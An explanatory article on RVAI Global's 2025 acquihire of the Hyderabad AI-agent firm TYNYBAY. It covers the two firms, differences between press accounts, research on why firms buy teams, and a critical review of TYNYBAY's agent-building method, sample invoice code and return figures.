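# RVAI Global's acquihire of TYNYBAY

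## What was announced, and who the two firms are

In September 2025 RVAI Global acquired TYNYBAY in what the two firms called an acquihire. RVAI, an Indian firm that had launched four months earlier, advises companies on artificial intelligence (AI) and finds them AI staff. TYNYBAY is a small Hyderabad firm that builds AI agents for banks, insurers and other businesses. RVAI did not disclose the price. All of TYNYBAY's employees, products and intellectual property moved to RVAI, according to a report by the news agency PTI, which Rediff published as *RVAI Global Acquires TYNYBAY*.

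Most of what the public knows about the deal comes from one press release on TYNYBAY's website, *RVAIGlobal Acquihires TYNYBAY to Build Next-Gen AI & Agentic Services Platform* (Gopu, 2025). Rohith Reddy Gopu, who wrote it, was TYNYBAY's co-founder and chief executive and one of the sellers.

An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly to gain its staff. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026), a paper on European competition law, gives some ordinary reasons for such a deal. The buyer gets a whole team whose members already know how to work together, and avoids the problems that non-compete clauses cause when a firm tries to hire people one by one. For a start-up that can't raise the money it needs, an acquihire can be a reasonable exit, since the founders and employees move to the buyer and the investors get something back. It is unknown whether TYNYBAY was in that position.

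An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of steps to finish a task, using other software as tools. The consulting firm Bain adds in *What Is Agentic AI and How Does It Work in Enterprises?* that such a system adjusts its course as conditions change. TYNYBAY offers banks agents for jobs such as debt collection. According to TYNYBAY's *Banking & Financial Services*, the collections agent works out which debts to chase first, sends each borrower a personal reminder, and negotiates a payment plan by chat or voice. An ordinary chatbot could help a clerk word the reminder, but the agent is supposed to do the clerk's whole sequence of steps. TYNYBAY also offers an agent that checks whether a customer's documents are genuine, compares them with several databases and flags anything that looks like fraud.

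Providers of agentic AI services design, build and run such agents for client companies. On its home page, *Beyond Automation*, TYNYBAY offers to design agents around a client's existing way of working, connect them to the client's systems, adapt the underlying models to the client's industry, monitor the agents afterwards, and teach the client's employees to manage them. Most of this is skilled labour done afresh for each client, so the staff are a large part of what a buyer of such a firm gets, whether or not the deal is called an acquihire.

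### RVAI Global

RVAI officially launched on 19 May 2025. The news agency IANS covered the launch in *RVAI Global announces official launch, bringing AI and innovation to enterprise world*, and Rediff carried a report from another agency, PTI, titled *RVAI Global Launches AI Services*. Both reports relied on the same company statement and used the same quotations from the founders.

The founders are Vijay Sivaram and Rohit Himatsingka. Sivaram comes from Quess Corp, which SightsIn Plus' *Quess Corp Appoints Lohit Bhatia as Chief Executive Officer* (2025) describes as India's largest staffing company. According to People Matters' *Vijay Sivaram*, he was on its founding team from 2007 and served as chief executive of its IT staffing business and its search and recruitment business. Himatsingka worked at Black Box, a technology services company in which the Indian conglomerate Essar held a major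 investment. Essar says the company was called AGC Networks until it took the name of Black Box Corporation, an American firm it had bought, and that by then it had about 3,500 employees and a presence in 30 countries.

*Pioneering the Next Wave of Intelligence*, on TYNYBAY's website, credits Sivaram with more than 22 years in workforce management, recruitment, AI and skills training, and Himatsingka with more than 20 years in strategy, investment, mergers and finance. Neither founder's biography there mentions building software. That doesn't count against them as founders of a consulting firm, but it suggests they would have had to find software expertise elsewhere.

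RVAI offers four lines of service: AI consulting and advisory, "AI-as-a-Service", agentic AI solutions, and AI talent solutions. The launch statement doesn't explain them. "As a service" usually means that clients rent a tool and pay as they use it, and "talent solutions" is the staffing trade's term for finding people. RVAI also offers to set up Global Capability Centres (GCCs) for large companies. A GCC is an office, often in India, where a multinational company runs technology or business work with its own staff instead of outsourcing it. Recruiting that staff is close to what Sivaram did at Quess. The founders also promised "centres of excellence", a common name for small expert teams that develop a skill for the rest of a company. They said they would serve banking, financial services and insurance, healthcare, telecom and retail.

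RVAI listed agentic AI among its services in May 2025, four months before it bought a firm that could build agents. Yet in September Himatsingka explained the purchase as a way to "expand beyond core AI capabilities and integrate agentic solutions". If RVAI needed TYNYBAY to add agents, it probably had little or no ability to build them when it launched. This is an inference from two company statements, and RVAI may have had a few engineers or partners that it never mentioned. But new consulting firms often advertise a service before they have the staff to provide it, which would explain both statements.

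### TYNYBAY

In the release, Gopu names Sandeep Reddy Anumula, Gavin Oliver Dawson, Karl Schubert and himself as co-founders, and Naresh Dasireddi and Krishna Teja as "founding members". Dawson was the firm's CSO at the time of the deal, though Gopu does not spell out the abbreviation. Gopu and Dawson have since joined RVAI's agentic AI division, which still trades under the TYNYBAY name.

TYNYBAY sells to banks and other financial companies, insurers, healthcare companies, retailers, and makers of consumer goods. RVAI lists nearly the same industries, plus telecom. In the release, Gopu mentions customer relationships "from the US to Australia" but doesn't name any customers or make clear which firm had those relationships.

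TYNYBAY moved into AI agents after starting in other work. The business directory Clutch lists its founding year as 2020 and describes it as a consultancy in "cloud native" software, which is built to run on rented computers in large data centres. Its listed specialities include DevOps (joining the work of writing software to the work of keeping it running) and containers (packages that let a program run the same way on any machine). The listing doesn't mention agents. It gives an hourly rate of $25 to $49 and a minimum project of $5,000, and includes a promise not to charge where the firm adds no value.

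Gopu's own record also suggests a change of trade, which may have come as late as 2024 or 2025. *KCD Hyderabad*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for shared cloud software, lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer of "TYNYBAY Inc" and as an organiser of a 2024 cloud-computing event in the city. CNCF expected more than 400 people at the event, its first in Hyderabad. By September 2025 Gopu was chief executive of a firm "specializing in agentic AI systems". The timing is uncertain because he could have organised the cloud event while his firm was already changing its business, and the Clutch listing has no date.

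TYNYBAY's cloud background is useful for agent work, because cloud engineers know how to host software, connect it securely to a client's databases and keep it running when one part fails. Both fields also use the term "orchestration". In cloud computing, "container orchestration" means deciding which machine runs which container. For agents, orchestration is the software that assigns each step of a process to an agent, tool or person and sets the order of the steps. But getting a language model to make sound decisions about an insurance claim is a different skill from keeping servers running. TYNYBAY can't have had many years of practice at it when RVAI bought the firm, because the language models that made such agents possible were only a few years old.

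### Where the accounts differ

Four accounts of the deal appeared within three days: the release, PTI's report, a second agency story from IANS, *RVAI Global acquihires TYNYBAY to build next-gen AI & Agentic services platform*, and a short item in the *Economic Times*, an Indian business newspaper. *AI startup RVAI acquihires Tynybay* (Mathew, 2025) reproduces the *Economic Times* item.

| Account | Date | Where it places RVAI | Word for the deal |
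|---|---|---|---|
| Gopu (press release) | 23 September | Bangalore, as the place of issue | acquihire |
| IANS | 24 September | Bengaluru, as the place of issue | acquihire |
| Rediff (from PTI) | 24 September | Mumbai, as headquarters | acquisition |
| Mathew (from the *Economic Times*) | 25 September | Bengaluru, as base | acquihire |

Gopu dated the release Tuesday 23 September, but both agencies reported that RVAI made its announcement on Wednesday the 24th. Agencies often pick up a release a day late and give that day as the announcement date, which would explain the difference.

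The *Economic Times* places RVAI in Bangalore (now Bengaluru), while PTI placed it in Mumbai in both May and September, and IANS filed its story on the launch from Mumbai. The *Economic Times* may have taken "Bangalore" from the head of a press release, but that shows only where someone issued the release. Mumbai looks a little more likely as the headquarters, though a young consulting firm can easily have people in both cities, and no official document is available to settle the question.

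In a typical acquihire, the buyer wants the engineers and has little use for their product, which often closes soon afterwards. This deal is closer to an ordinary acquisition, because PTI reported that TYNYBAY's products and intellectual property moved to RVAI along with its staff, and RVAI has kept the brand. The two terms are compatible, since an acquihire is still the purchase of a company, as Haekens points out, and European merger law treats it as one. "Acquihire" describes the buyer's motive, and the firms, which chose the word themselves, may have meant only that RVAI cared most about the team. The word is also convenient when the price is small, but no price was disclosed, so it is a guess whether that applies here.

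The deal differs from a "reverse acquihire", in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired both co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the start-up $620 million to license its models. Inflection remained an independent company with almost no staff. Nothing in the reports on TYNYBAY suggests that RVAI left such a company behind.

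The four accounts are not independent of one another. The IANS story follows the release nearly word for word, including the promise of a "unified powerhouse", and newspapers then carried it, as in Lokmat Times' *RVAI Global acquihires TYNYBAY to build next-gen AI & Agentic services platform* (2025). The *Economic Times* item cites a press release. Venture Intelligence's *RVAI Global buys AI systems and automation startup Tynybay* summarises the *Economic Times* item and adds a line about TYNYBAY's agents that reads like the firm's marketing. Only PTI added substantive details, reporting the transfer of staff, products and intellectual property and that RVAI was not disclosing the price. No journalist appears to have interviewed a client, a former employee or a competitor.

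### What is not public

Neither firm has disclosed the price. They also haven't disclosed whether RVAI paid in cash, its own shares or both, or whether part of the payment depends on the founders staying.

TYNYBAY's size is almost as obscure. The best available estimate is Clutch's band of 10 to 49 employees. Techlist's *TYNYBAY*, an automatically compiled profile, lists 49 employees and $5.7 million in annual revenue, but it also gives the headcount as "4+" and cites no source for any of these numbers. The 49 may simply be the upper limit of Clutch's band. The revenue figure looks too high, because 49 people each billing 2,000 hours a year at $49, the highest hourly rate in the listing, would bring in about $4.8 million, and few consultancies bill every hour of every employee. The firm may charge more for agents than it did for cloud work, but neither the headcount of 49 nor the revenue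 figure is reliable enough to use.

The clients are not named either. In OpenUK's profile of him, *Rohith Reddy Gopu*, the chief executive mentions having worked with organisations including the IT company TCS, an institute of the Indian space agency ISRO, and the insurers HDFC Life, Tata AIG and Edelweiss Tokio. But he is describing a career of nearly two decades, most of it before TYNYBAY existed, and he doesn't claim that any of them bought an agent from the firm.

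The legal form of the deal is also unclear. RVAI could have bought TYNYBAY's shares, or it could have bought the products and intellectual property and given the employees new contracts. Nor is it clear which TYNYBAY legal entity RVAI dealt with. "Inc" is an American suffix, and Clutch lists addresses in Walnut, California, and Madhapur, a technology district of Hyderabad. This suggests an American company with an Indian office or subsidiary, a common arrangement for Indian start-ups that want American customers.

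Indian companies have to file annual accounts with the government, which would normally settle some of this, but web searches turn up no Indian filing for RVAI Global or TYNYBAY. The nearest match is *R V Global Private Limited*, listed on Tofler, a Mumbai company that dates from 2009 and has different directors and no apparent connection with the deal. RVAI may well have registered under another name, or its filings may be in parts of the register that search engines don't reach. If it is an Indian company, its accounts for the year to March 2026 would cover the purchase and might show what it cost.

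A news search also found no reports about RVAI from after September 2025, whether of a new client, an investment or another acquisition.

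## The case for the deal and the case against it

RVAI and TYNYBAY complain that a bank that buys an AI tool still has to find a use for it, connect it to its own systems and train people to work with it, and may never learn whether any of this saved money. In Gopu's press release, Sivaram argues that large companies now want "AI ecosystems that deliver measurable business value". "Ecosystem" is a vague word, but here it means that the client asks for a result, such as cheaper debt collection, and the supplier assembles what is needed to achieve it.

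Neither firm was well placed to make that offer alone, because TYNYBAY didn't have a staffing business and RVAI probably couldn't build agents. After the deal, an insurer that wanted to settle claims faster could go to RVAI for the whole job. RVAI's consultants would choose which part of the process to automate, TYNYBAY's engineers would build the agent and connect it to the insurer's systems, and RVAI's recruiters would find people to supervise it. TYNYBAY would then monitor and correct the agent. If the agent failed, the insurer would have one firm to hold responsible, whereas several suppliers sharing the project could blame one another.

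RVAI was also supposed to bring customers. It had been open for only four months, so these were probably contacts from the founders' years at Quess and Black Box, which can help a lot in selling to large companies. But TYNYBAY seems to have brought some selling ability too. Its website lists Gopu as chief AI officer of RVAI's agentic AI division and Dawson as the division's chief revenue officer, a role that suggests RVAI wanted more than engineers.

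Entrepreneur India's *RevRag.AI Acquires GenStaq.ai to Strengthen Enterprise AI Agent Capabilities* describes another Indian deal, in which RevRag, a Bengaluru firm with a working sales operation, bought GenStaq, a start-up whose software runs and coordinates language models. "Infra alone does not scale without distribution," said GenStaq's chief executive, Mayan Kansal, meaning that good technology still needs someone to sell it. RVAI could make the same argument. But RevRag had already used GenStaq's software as a client, while nothing public suggests that RVAI had ever used a TYNYBAY agent.

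### What the founders' claims would have to mean

The release quotes four founders, none of whom gives a number. Their claims could still be tested if the firms made them more precise.

Sivaram's "measurable business value" would require a client to record the cost of a process before and after introducing the agent. *Agentic Services, 2026* (2026), a study of suppliers in this market by the analyst firm HFS Research, has a usable threshold. To take part, a supplier must share at least three client case studies in which productivity rose by 15% or more, new revenue came to 5% or more, or agents replaced services that people used to perform. TYNYBAY promises much more on its home page, a 40% cut in operating costs, but doesn't name a client or give a starting cost or period.

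Himatsingka promises "autonomy, adaptability, and human-in-the-loop collaboration". Human-in-the-loop means that a person reviews or approves some of the agent's steps, which limits its autonomy. The two can coexist if the supplier states which steps need a person. *Human + AI* (Dawson, 2025), an article on TYNYBAY's website dated eight months before the deal, gives the firm's rule as "AI recommends, humans decide", with unusual cases going to experts. A client could test autonomy by counting the cases an agent finishes without a correction, and the quality of its advice by counting the recommendations reviewers reject. If the agent is adaptable, these figures should not get worse after the client changes a form or a rule.

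Gopu wants to "scale our mission of bringing adaptive, agent-driven AI to enterprise environments". At a minimum, that means more clients using agents daily than TYNYBAY had before the deal. Any services firm can grow by adding staff, so a stricter test is whether the number of working agents grows faster than the number of engineers who look after them. Only then would each new client cost less to serve.

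Dawson hopes to "move beyond experimentation and deliver enterprise-ready agentic solutions". Many companies have tried an agent on a small scale without letting it do real work, so the natural test is how many agents are in production, with clients relying on their output. HFS Research asks for at least three large case studies, all in production, and for customers who are willing to talk. TYNYBAY promises to have agents "processing real workflows" four to eight weeks after a project starts, which a client could check by noting when its agent first handles live cases. Dawson's article describes underwriters who review three times as many policies and loan approvals that take hours instead of days, but outsiders can't check these results because the article doesn't name a client or explain how the results were measured.

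### Why buy a team

RVAI sells recruitment services, so it is a little surprising that it bought a team when it could have recruited one. In *Acqui-hiring*, Coyle and Polsky (2013) asked why large technology companies in Silicon Valley bought start-ups when Californian law let them simply hire the engineers away. After interviewing founders, investors and lawyers, they concluded that the main reason was social, because engineers who abandoned their investors risked their standing in a close-knit community. Tax advantages also helped. It is unclear how far this explanation applies in Hyderabad, or whether TYNYBAY had outside investors.

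A second explanation fits RVAI better. Xiao and Lindholm Dahlstrand (2024), in *Acqui-hiring and deep-tech ventures*, argue that a company can't easily identify the right people to hire for a technology it doesn't yet understand. Some of the knowledge also lies in a team's shared habits and its members' sense of who knows what, so hiring one employee doesn't transfer it. They examined 213 purchases of Swedish technology firms and classed 47 as acquihires. Firms in fields such as AI and cloud computing had about 2.8 times the odds of being in that group. After adjustment for finances and other differences between the firms, the figure fell to 2.4 and the statistical evidence was weaker.

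TYNYBAY resembles the Swedish firms that were acquihired, most of which were no more than ten years old and had 15 employees or fewer. But the study counted a deal as an acquihire if at least one founder or key employee stayed with the business or moved to the buyer, which is only weak evidence of why the buyer wanted the company.

The best evidence that an existing team is worth paying for comes from TYNYBAY's own industry. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) describes a study of 1,004 projects at Wipro, a software services company in Bangalore. Huckman, Staats and their colleague David Upton counted how often the members of each team had worked together in the previous three years and adjusted for team size. When this measure of familiarity rose by 50%, defects fell by 19% and departures from budget fell by 30%. Familiarity also predicted performance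 better than the experience of the individual members or the project manager did.

This supports the deal, with some reservations. Good managers may keep successful teams together, so familiarity may be partly a result of good work as well as a cause. Huckman and Staats also warn that most research on familiarity covers fairly routine work, and that the benefit may disappear when work is more innovative. Building agents involves both routine engineering, such as connecting an agent to a bank's database, and work that is new to almost everyone, such as deciding how far to trust the agent's judgement.

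Even so, RVAI could have had the team without buying the company. Employers sometimes hire a whole group from another firm, which is called a "lift-out". Groysberg and Abrahams, who studied more than 40 high-profile lift-outs, found that such groups can make an impact quickly because they already trust one another, though a failed lift-out can lose the employer money and damage its credibility. Rediff reported that RVAI also got TYNYBAY's products and intellectual property, which it would not have got by hiring only the engineers. The purchase also brought whatever client references TYNYBAY had. A four-month-old consulting firm has almost no finished work to show, and a bank is unlikely to be its first customer for an agent that handles debts, so the references may have been worth as much to RVAI as the software.

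*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) offers a less friendly explanation, that the buyer wants to remove a competing employer. Suppose an engineer produces 100 a year at a start-up and would produce 120 at the buyer. Apart from her wage, working at the start-up is worth 30 to her, and the lowest wage either firm can pay her is 40. To hire her away, the buyer would have to pay 130, which is the 100 the start-up would pay to keep her plus the 30 she would lose by leaving. That is more than she would produce. If the buyer purchases the start-up instead, it pays the owners 60 for their lost profit and pays her only 40, because nobody else is bidding for her. It spends 100 and gets 120, and she is worse off. The model assumes that very few employers can make full use of her skills. That is hard to believe of Hyderabad, which has many technology companies, and RVAI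 was too small to have much power over wages there.

A partnership would have been the cautious choice. Analysys Mason's *AI and data software providers are turning to acquisitions*, which covers suppliers to telecoms companies, calls partnerships relatively low-risk and says they need little money up front and often less work to connect the two firms' systems. But finding a partner and agreeing terms can be slow, and a partner can also work for a competitor or sell itself to one. That danger was real in 2025, when the suppliers that Analysys Mason tracks made as many acquisitions in the first half of the year as in all of 2024, and almost 70% of them involved agentic AI. RVAI may have worried that a richer company would buy the team if it waited.

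Gala and Mueller (2024) argue in *Acquihires by SMEs as a strategic response to industry digitalization* that as digital technology spreads through an established industry, its firms come to rely on outside technology suppliers. Large firms can respond with conventional mergers, joint ventures or investments in start-ups. Small and medium-sized firms may prefer an acquihire, which brings the missing skill inside the company. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether firms that make acquihires become less dependent on those suppliers.

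RVAI fits the argument only in part. It lacked a technical skill and bought a small team that had it, but it is a new AI firm, whereas Gala and Mueller write about established industries. The purchase also didn't end its dependence on outsiders, since a firm of this size almost certainly builds its agents on language models from larger companies. The argument applies more directly to RVAI's potential clients. A medium-sized insurer that worried about relying on technology suppliers could acquihire a few agent builders and would then need RVAI less.

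### The sceptics' case

No published criticism of this deal appears to exist, which is normal for such a small purchase and isn't evidence for or against it. The case against the deal therefore has to rest on general doubts about businesses of this kind and on gaps in what the two firms have disclosed.

The most basic doubt is whether agents are reliable enough to run a whole process. TYNYBAY advertises 99.9% accuracy without defining it. If that means 99.9% of individual decisions are correct, and an insurance claim takes twenty decisions, about one claim in fifty will still contain an error. Analysys Mason warns that hallucination, a model's tendency to produce false information, is especially harmful in critical processes and in direct dealings with customers. Debt collection involves both. Employees can check the agent's work, but more checking reduces the client's savings.

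Even a reliable agent may not pay for itself. The client has to cover the cost of building, connecting, running and supervising it, and sceptics point to the many AI projects that have brought no return. They could also object to the companies' best argument, that one supplier can advise, build, staff and run the system. Unlike an independent consultant, that supplier's advisers have a reason to recommend an agent where a simpler program, or no program at all, would do.

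If RVAI paid mainly for a team, it could lose most of what it bought if those employees resign. Research that Bar-Isaac and colleagues review suggests that employees who arrive through an acquisition leave sooner than those a company hires directly. They also cite a finding that buyers break up more than 20% of acquihired teams, which loses the familiarity that made the team valuable. RVAI may also have had trouble judging the team. A firm that doesn't know enough about agents to recruit engineers one at a time will also find it hard to tell a good team from a mediocre one.

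Much larger companies want the same clients. AI labs and integrators (the big services firms that install and connect business software) sell help with agents, and software companies have been buying agent builders. IBM bought Seek AI, for example, and Salesforce bought Convergence.ai. A bank that already uses Salesforce may prefer its agent to one from a small, unfamiliar firm.

Better models are also a threat, since a new model may be able to do unaided what a client used to pay a specialist to arrange. In PwC's *TEDAI San Francisco 2025*, Sudheesh Nair, who builds agent systems, says that if an agent company is waiting for the model to do the work, "then you are not necessary". He argues that models give varying results while companies want repeatable ones, and that a specialist earns its fee by making the results repeatable. TYNYBAY could make the same argument, but it would be more convincing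 if the company could point to a client for whom it had done this.

### Where the two sides part

The optimists and the sceptics disagree on four questions that evidence could answer:

1. Can agents of this kind run a business process without a person? The evidence would be the share of real cases that agents finish correctly with no help, next to the error rate of the employees who did the work before.
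2. Do companies that buy agents earn a return? That requires the full cost, including supervision and the correction of mistakes, and a comparison with similar work done without an agent.
3. Do acquired teams stay? Researchers can count how many acquired employees remain after one, two and three years, compare them with people the same buyers hired directly, and check whether the founders are among those who left.
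4. Can a small services firm compete with AI labs and integrators? Contracts won against them would count in its favour, especially if clients renewed at prices that left the firm a profit.

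## How TYNYBAY says it builds an agent

TYNYBAY calls its method the Minimum Agentic Product (MAP). Its engineers pick one business process, build the smallest agent that can complete it from start to finish, deploy the agent within weeks and then move on to a neighbouring process. *MAP vs MLP* (Gopu, 2025) described the method eight months before the sale to RVAI. It is the fullest public account of how the firm works, though it is also an advertisement.

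Gopu contrasts MAP with the "minimum lovable product" (MLP), which has enough polish for people to enjoy using it. He accepts that an MLP suits consumer apps, but argues that companies buy AI to get work done, and that a supplier who focuses on charm can spend nine months on an interface and a chatbot's personality and still launch something that can't do real work. He estimates that an MLP takes 6 to 12 months and an MAP 4 to 8 weeks. He would judge an MAP by the time and money it saves rather than by how much its users like it, which is his measure for an MLP.

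MAP has four principles, each of which Gopu puts as a question:

- **Autonomous first:** can the agent run without a person stepping in?
- **Process complete:** does it handle the entire workflow?
- **Value immediate:** does it bring a measurable benefit from the first day?
- **Scale ready:** can it cope with the volume of the client's live business?

Gopu is probably right that nobody needs to love an invoice system. But he doesn't name a supplier that uses the MLP approach. A bank is more likely to compare TYNYBAY with another firm that builds plain back-office agents, or with ordinary automation software, and he doesn't compare MAP with either.

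### Week 1: choosing a process

TYNYBAY spends the first week looking for work that is repetitive, follows clear rules, comes in large volumes and already causes trouble. It then scores the candidates, which in Gopu's example are invoice processing and customer onboarding (setting up accounts for new customers). The hours in this table follow from his other figures.

| | Invoices | Onboarding |
|---|---|---|
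| Cases a month | 10,000 | 500 |
| Minutes per case | 15 | 120 |
| Hours a month | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Share that an agent could do | 95% | 60% |
| Hours saved a month | 2,375 | 600 |
| Error rate | 5% | 2% |
| "ROI score" | 9.2 | 6.8 |

Gopu gives no formula for the ROI (return on investment) score. Automating invoices would save about four times as many hours, but its score is only about a third higher, so the score can't simply be proportional to hours saved. The inputs also don't include the cost of building each agent, which is needed to calculate a return.

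The choice also depends heavily on the figure of 15 minutes an invoice. Gosmar and Zenezini (2026), in *MADP*, describe an invoice-reading system from Tesisquare, an Italian company where Gosmar heads AI, and estimate that manual handling takes about two minutes an invoice. At that speed, 10,000 invoices a month would take 333 hours, an agent would save 317 of those hours, and onboarding would be the better place to start. But they also estimate that a company needs 20 people to enter and check 100,000 invoices a year. If each person works 220 eight-hour days a year, that is about 21 minutes an invoice. The two-minute figure probably covers only reading the invoice and typing it in, while the staffing estimate includes the other work involved in processing it. An agent that only reads invoices would save only the reading and typing time.

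### Weeks 2 and 3: building the agent

Over the next two weeks the engineers write the agent's core logic and connect it to the client's systems. Gopu illustrates this with a short piece of code for an invoice agent, which he labels "Real Implementation". The program takes each invoice through a fixed sequence:

1. It extracts the data, such as the supplier, the amounts and the dates.
2. It validates the data, meaning that it runs some checks on them.
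3. If a check fails, it escalates the invoice to a person and stops there.
4. If the checks pass, it processes the invoice, for example by scheduling the payment.
5. It logs the transaction as a record for compliance.

Suppose an invoice lists 1,000 plus 180 in tax, for a total of 1,180, and the supplier has written the due date of 5 April as 05/04. If the agent misreads the total as 1,810, a sensible check would add the first two amounts, find that they don't match the total, and send the invoice to a clerk. But if the agent reads the amounts correctly and takes the date in American format, as 4 May, the checks pass because the sums agree and the date is valid. The program then schedules the payment a month late and logs it as normal. No clerk sees the invoice, because the program escalates only when a check fails.

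Gopu doesn't show what his validation step checks. Gosmar and Zenezini list theirs: the subtotal plus tax must equal the total, the invoice date must come before the due date, and the tax rate must be legal. Checks like these test whether the extracted data are consistent and plausible, but not whether they match the invoice. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, point out the same weakness in a publicly shared invoice program. The program repairs badly formatted output, looks for duplicates and searches a database for a matching record, but a plausible misreading could still pass.

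In a test on 100 documents, Gosmar and Zenezini's system got every required field right in 92.5% of them with automatic checks alone, and in 98.5% once people reviewed the doubtful ones. On 10,000 invoices, those rates would leave 750 and 150 with a mistake. If Gopu's 5% error rate refers to the client's clerks, they make mistakes on 500, so an unsupervised agent of this quality would do worse. The test was small and Gosmar works for the company that built the system, so the exact percentages don't mean much for TYNYBAY. The Tesisquare system also sends an invoice to a reviewer when its confidence score for a reading falls below a threshold, usually between 80% and 90%. Gopu's sample lacks this safeguard, which gives a misread date some chance of reaching a person.

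The sample logs an invoice only after processing it. Unless the escalation step keeps its own record, the client can't tell from the log how many invoices went to people, and so can't check whether the agent was handling 95% of them. The sample also doesn't cover what happens if the person never responds. One approval program that Tang and colleagues examined passes the case to a manager after a time limit.

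Reviewers also need a good screen. Tesisquare's screen shows the document beside the extracted data and highlights doubtful fields. Tesisquare's reviewers take about 45 seconds per invoice, compared with 120 seconds by hand, so some of the polish that Gopu dismisses can save money. TYNYBAY's working code may well include all of this, since Gopu was explaining a principle to business readers and a full program would have been too long.

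By one common definition, the sample isn't an agent. *Building effective agents*, by the AI lab Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, where code written in advance fixes the steps, from agents, where the model decides what to do next. Gopu's program is a workflow, unless a model makes choices inside one of its steps. That isn't a flaw in a program for invoices, because Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need consistent results.

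This approach is also close to what other builders do. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents that were in use or on trial. They found that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control. TYNYBAY advertises agents that "think, learn, and act independently", but the sample code does none of these things.

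### Weeks 4 and 5: going live

In the fourth week TYNYBAY runs the agent in shadow mode, where it works alongside the existing process but its output doesn't take effect, and the engineers compare the results. If the agent misreads an invoice, the clerk's version still goes into the accounts. The engineers then shift live work to the agent gradually, perhaps a tenth of the invoices at first and more as the results hold up. In one part of his article Gopu puts all of this in week 4, along with "immediate production use", but in another he puts live use in week 5. He doesn't say what percentage of the work should move at each stage or what error rate should stop the shift.

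A week of shadow mode is a fair test for invoices. The client would handle about 2,300 of them, and an agent with 99.9% accuracy would get two or three wrong, so a much worse agent would stand out. At a 5% error rate, the clerks would get more than a hundred wrong, so someone has to check the original invoice whenever clerk and agent disagree. If both made the same mistake, it would go unnoticed.

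A week in shadow mode is too short to test an onboarding agent. The client would see only about 115 cases, and an agent with 99.9% accuracy would make about one mistake every nine weeks, so a week without mistakes would be weak evidence of accuracy. Shadow mode provides even weaker evidence for lending, because the bank can immediately compare the agent's decision with an underwriter's but may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays.

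Gosmar and Zenezini recommend starting with a lot of human review and reducing it as accuracy improves, because their system makes more errors with new suppliers. TYNYBAY's gradual shift could work the same way if people checked most of the early live invoices. Gopu mentions "parallel processing validation" but doesn't make clear whether it continues after the agent goes live.

### Week 5 onwards: adding agents

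Gopu's expansion plan starts with an agent that only extracts invoice data, in weeks 1 to 4. TYNYBAY then adds a validation agent in weeks 5 to 8 and a payment agent in weeks 9 to 12. Gopu speaks of "complete automation" only once the payment agent is added. From week 13, the plan covers purchase orders.

This conflicts with his second principle, that an MAP handles an entire workflow. The first agent does only one step, and the client would have to wait about three months for the whole process and for most of the 2,375 hours. The slower plan is safer, though, because clerks who still validate and pay the invoices have a chance to catch the extraction agent's mistakes. Once the payment agent is deployed, a mistake can send money to the wrong place unnoticed, so that step needs its own shadow period, but Gopu mentions shadow mode only for the first deployment.

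Agents that work together also need orchestration, so that each does its step at the right time. Gopu's diagram links an invoice agent to others for payments, vendors and reconciliation (checking that two sets of records agree), but doesn't show how they divide the work. Fixed code could assign the steps, or a central model could split up each job and hand out the parts. Anthropic suggests using a central model for tasks whose steps can't be predicted, but invoices rarely need one.

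Gopu also claims that the agents "learn from each other". He doesn't explain how, and language models don't do this unless developers build a way for them to. In the Tesisquare system, a person's correction changes the model's instructions, and the system then applies the lesson to similar invoices still in the queue. TYNYBAY may have something like this, but the sample code doesn't include it.

### The return comparison

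Gopu compares two hypothetical projects to show that a MAP gives a better return than an MLP. The MLP costs 1,000,000 and takes 12 months to bring any benefit. Only 30% of the intended users adopt it, and it makes their work 20% more efficient. The MAP costs 200,000 and takes one month. All the intended users adopt it, and it makes their work 60% more efficient. He concludes that the MAP's return is "5x higher, 10x faster".

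His inputs give a different answer. If the benefit is adoption multiplied by efficiency gain, the MLP scores 0.06 and the MAP 0.60, ten times as much. The MAP also costs a fifth as much, so its benefit per unit of cost is 50 times higher. The figure of 5 matches only the difference in cost, and going from twelve months to one is 12 times faster, not 10.

Correcting the sum wouldn't make the comparison reliable, because Gopu gives no source for the inputs. He explains the 100% adoption with the comment "It's automated", meaning that employees can't choose whether to use the agent. They may still distrust its output and redo the work, which would lower the real gain. Yet at the end of the article he lists "5x better ROI" among the results he says TYNYBAY has achieved for "dozens of enterprises", none of which he names.

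### What TYNYBAY sells

TYNYBAY's *Transform Banking with AI* lists four agents for banks. The loan origination agent takes an application, extracts data from the documents, confirms the applicant's income and employment, and makes a credit decision within minutes. The credit analysis agent reads financial statements, weighs more than 100 data points and recommends whether to lend, with reasons. The other two, described earlier, check documents for fraud and collect debts. A mistake by the loan agent could cost the bank far more than one by the document agent, because a wrong credit decision can put a whole loan at risk, while a false fraud alert mostly wastes a clerk's time.

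The four insurance agents do more modest work. According to TYNYBAY's *Revolutionize Insurance with AI*, one sorts incoming requests for cover and copies their data into the insurer's pricing system. Two extract records of past losses and lists of insured property, and the fourth flags policies 60 to 90 days before they expire and sends reminders. Most of this work is reading, copying and routing, which suits the MAP method well.

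TYNYBAY advertises the same three figures (4 to 8 weeks, 40% lower costs, 99.9% accuracy) for every industry. TYNYBAY's *Advancing Healthcare with AI* gives them for its healthcare agents, including one that predicts sepsis and another that adjusts doses of medicine. An agent that predicts an illness is very unlikely to be exactly as accurate as one that copies numbers from a form, and it isn't clear what accuracy would mean for an agent that negotiates a payment plan. The figures are probably general marketing rather than measurements of individual agents.

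The 4-to-8-week figure is the easiest of the three to believe, at least for a single narrow agent, though a large bank can take that long just to approve access to its systems. TYNYBAY says it deploys "pre-trained agents", which would save time if much of the work carries over from one client to the next. But it also promises agents tailored to each client, and Gopu's schedule includes two weeks of new development. The amount of reuse matters to RVAI because reusable agents would keep some of their value if the engineers left.

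### The two client cases

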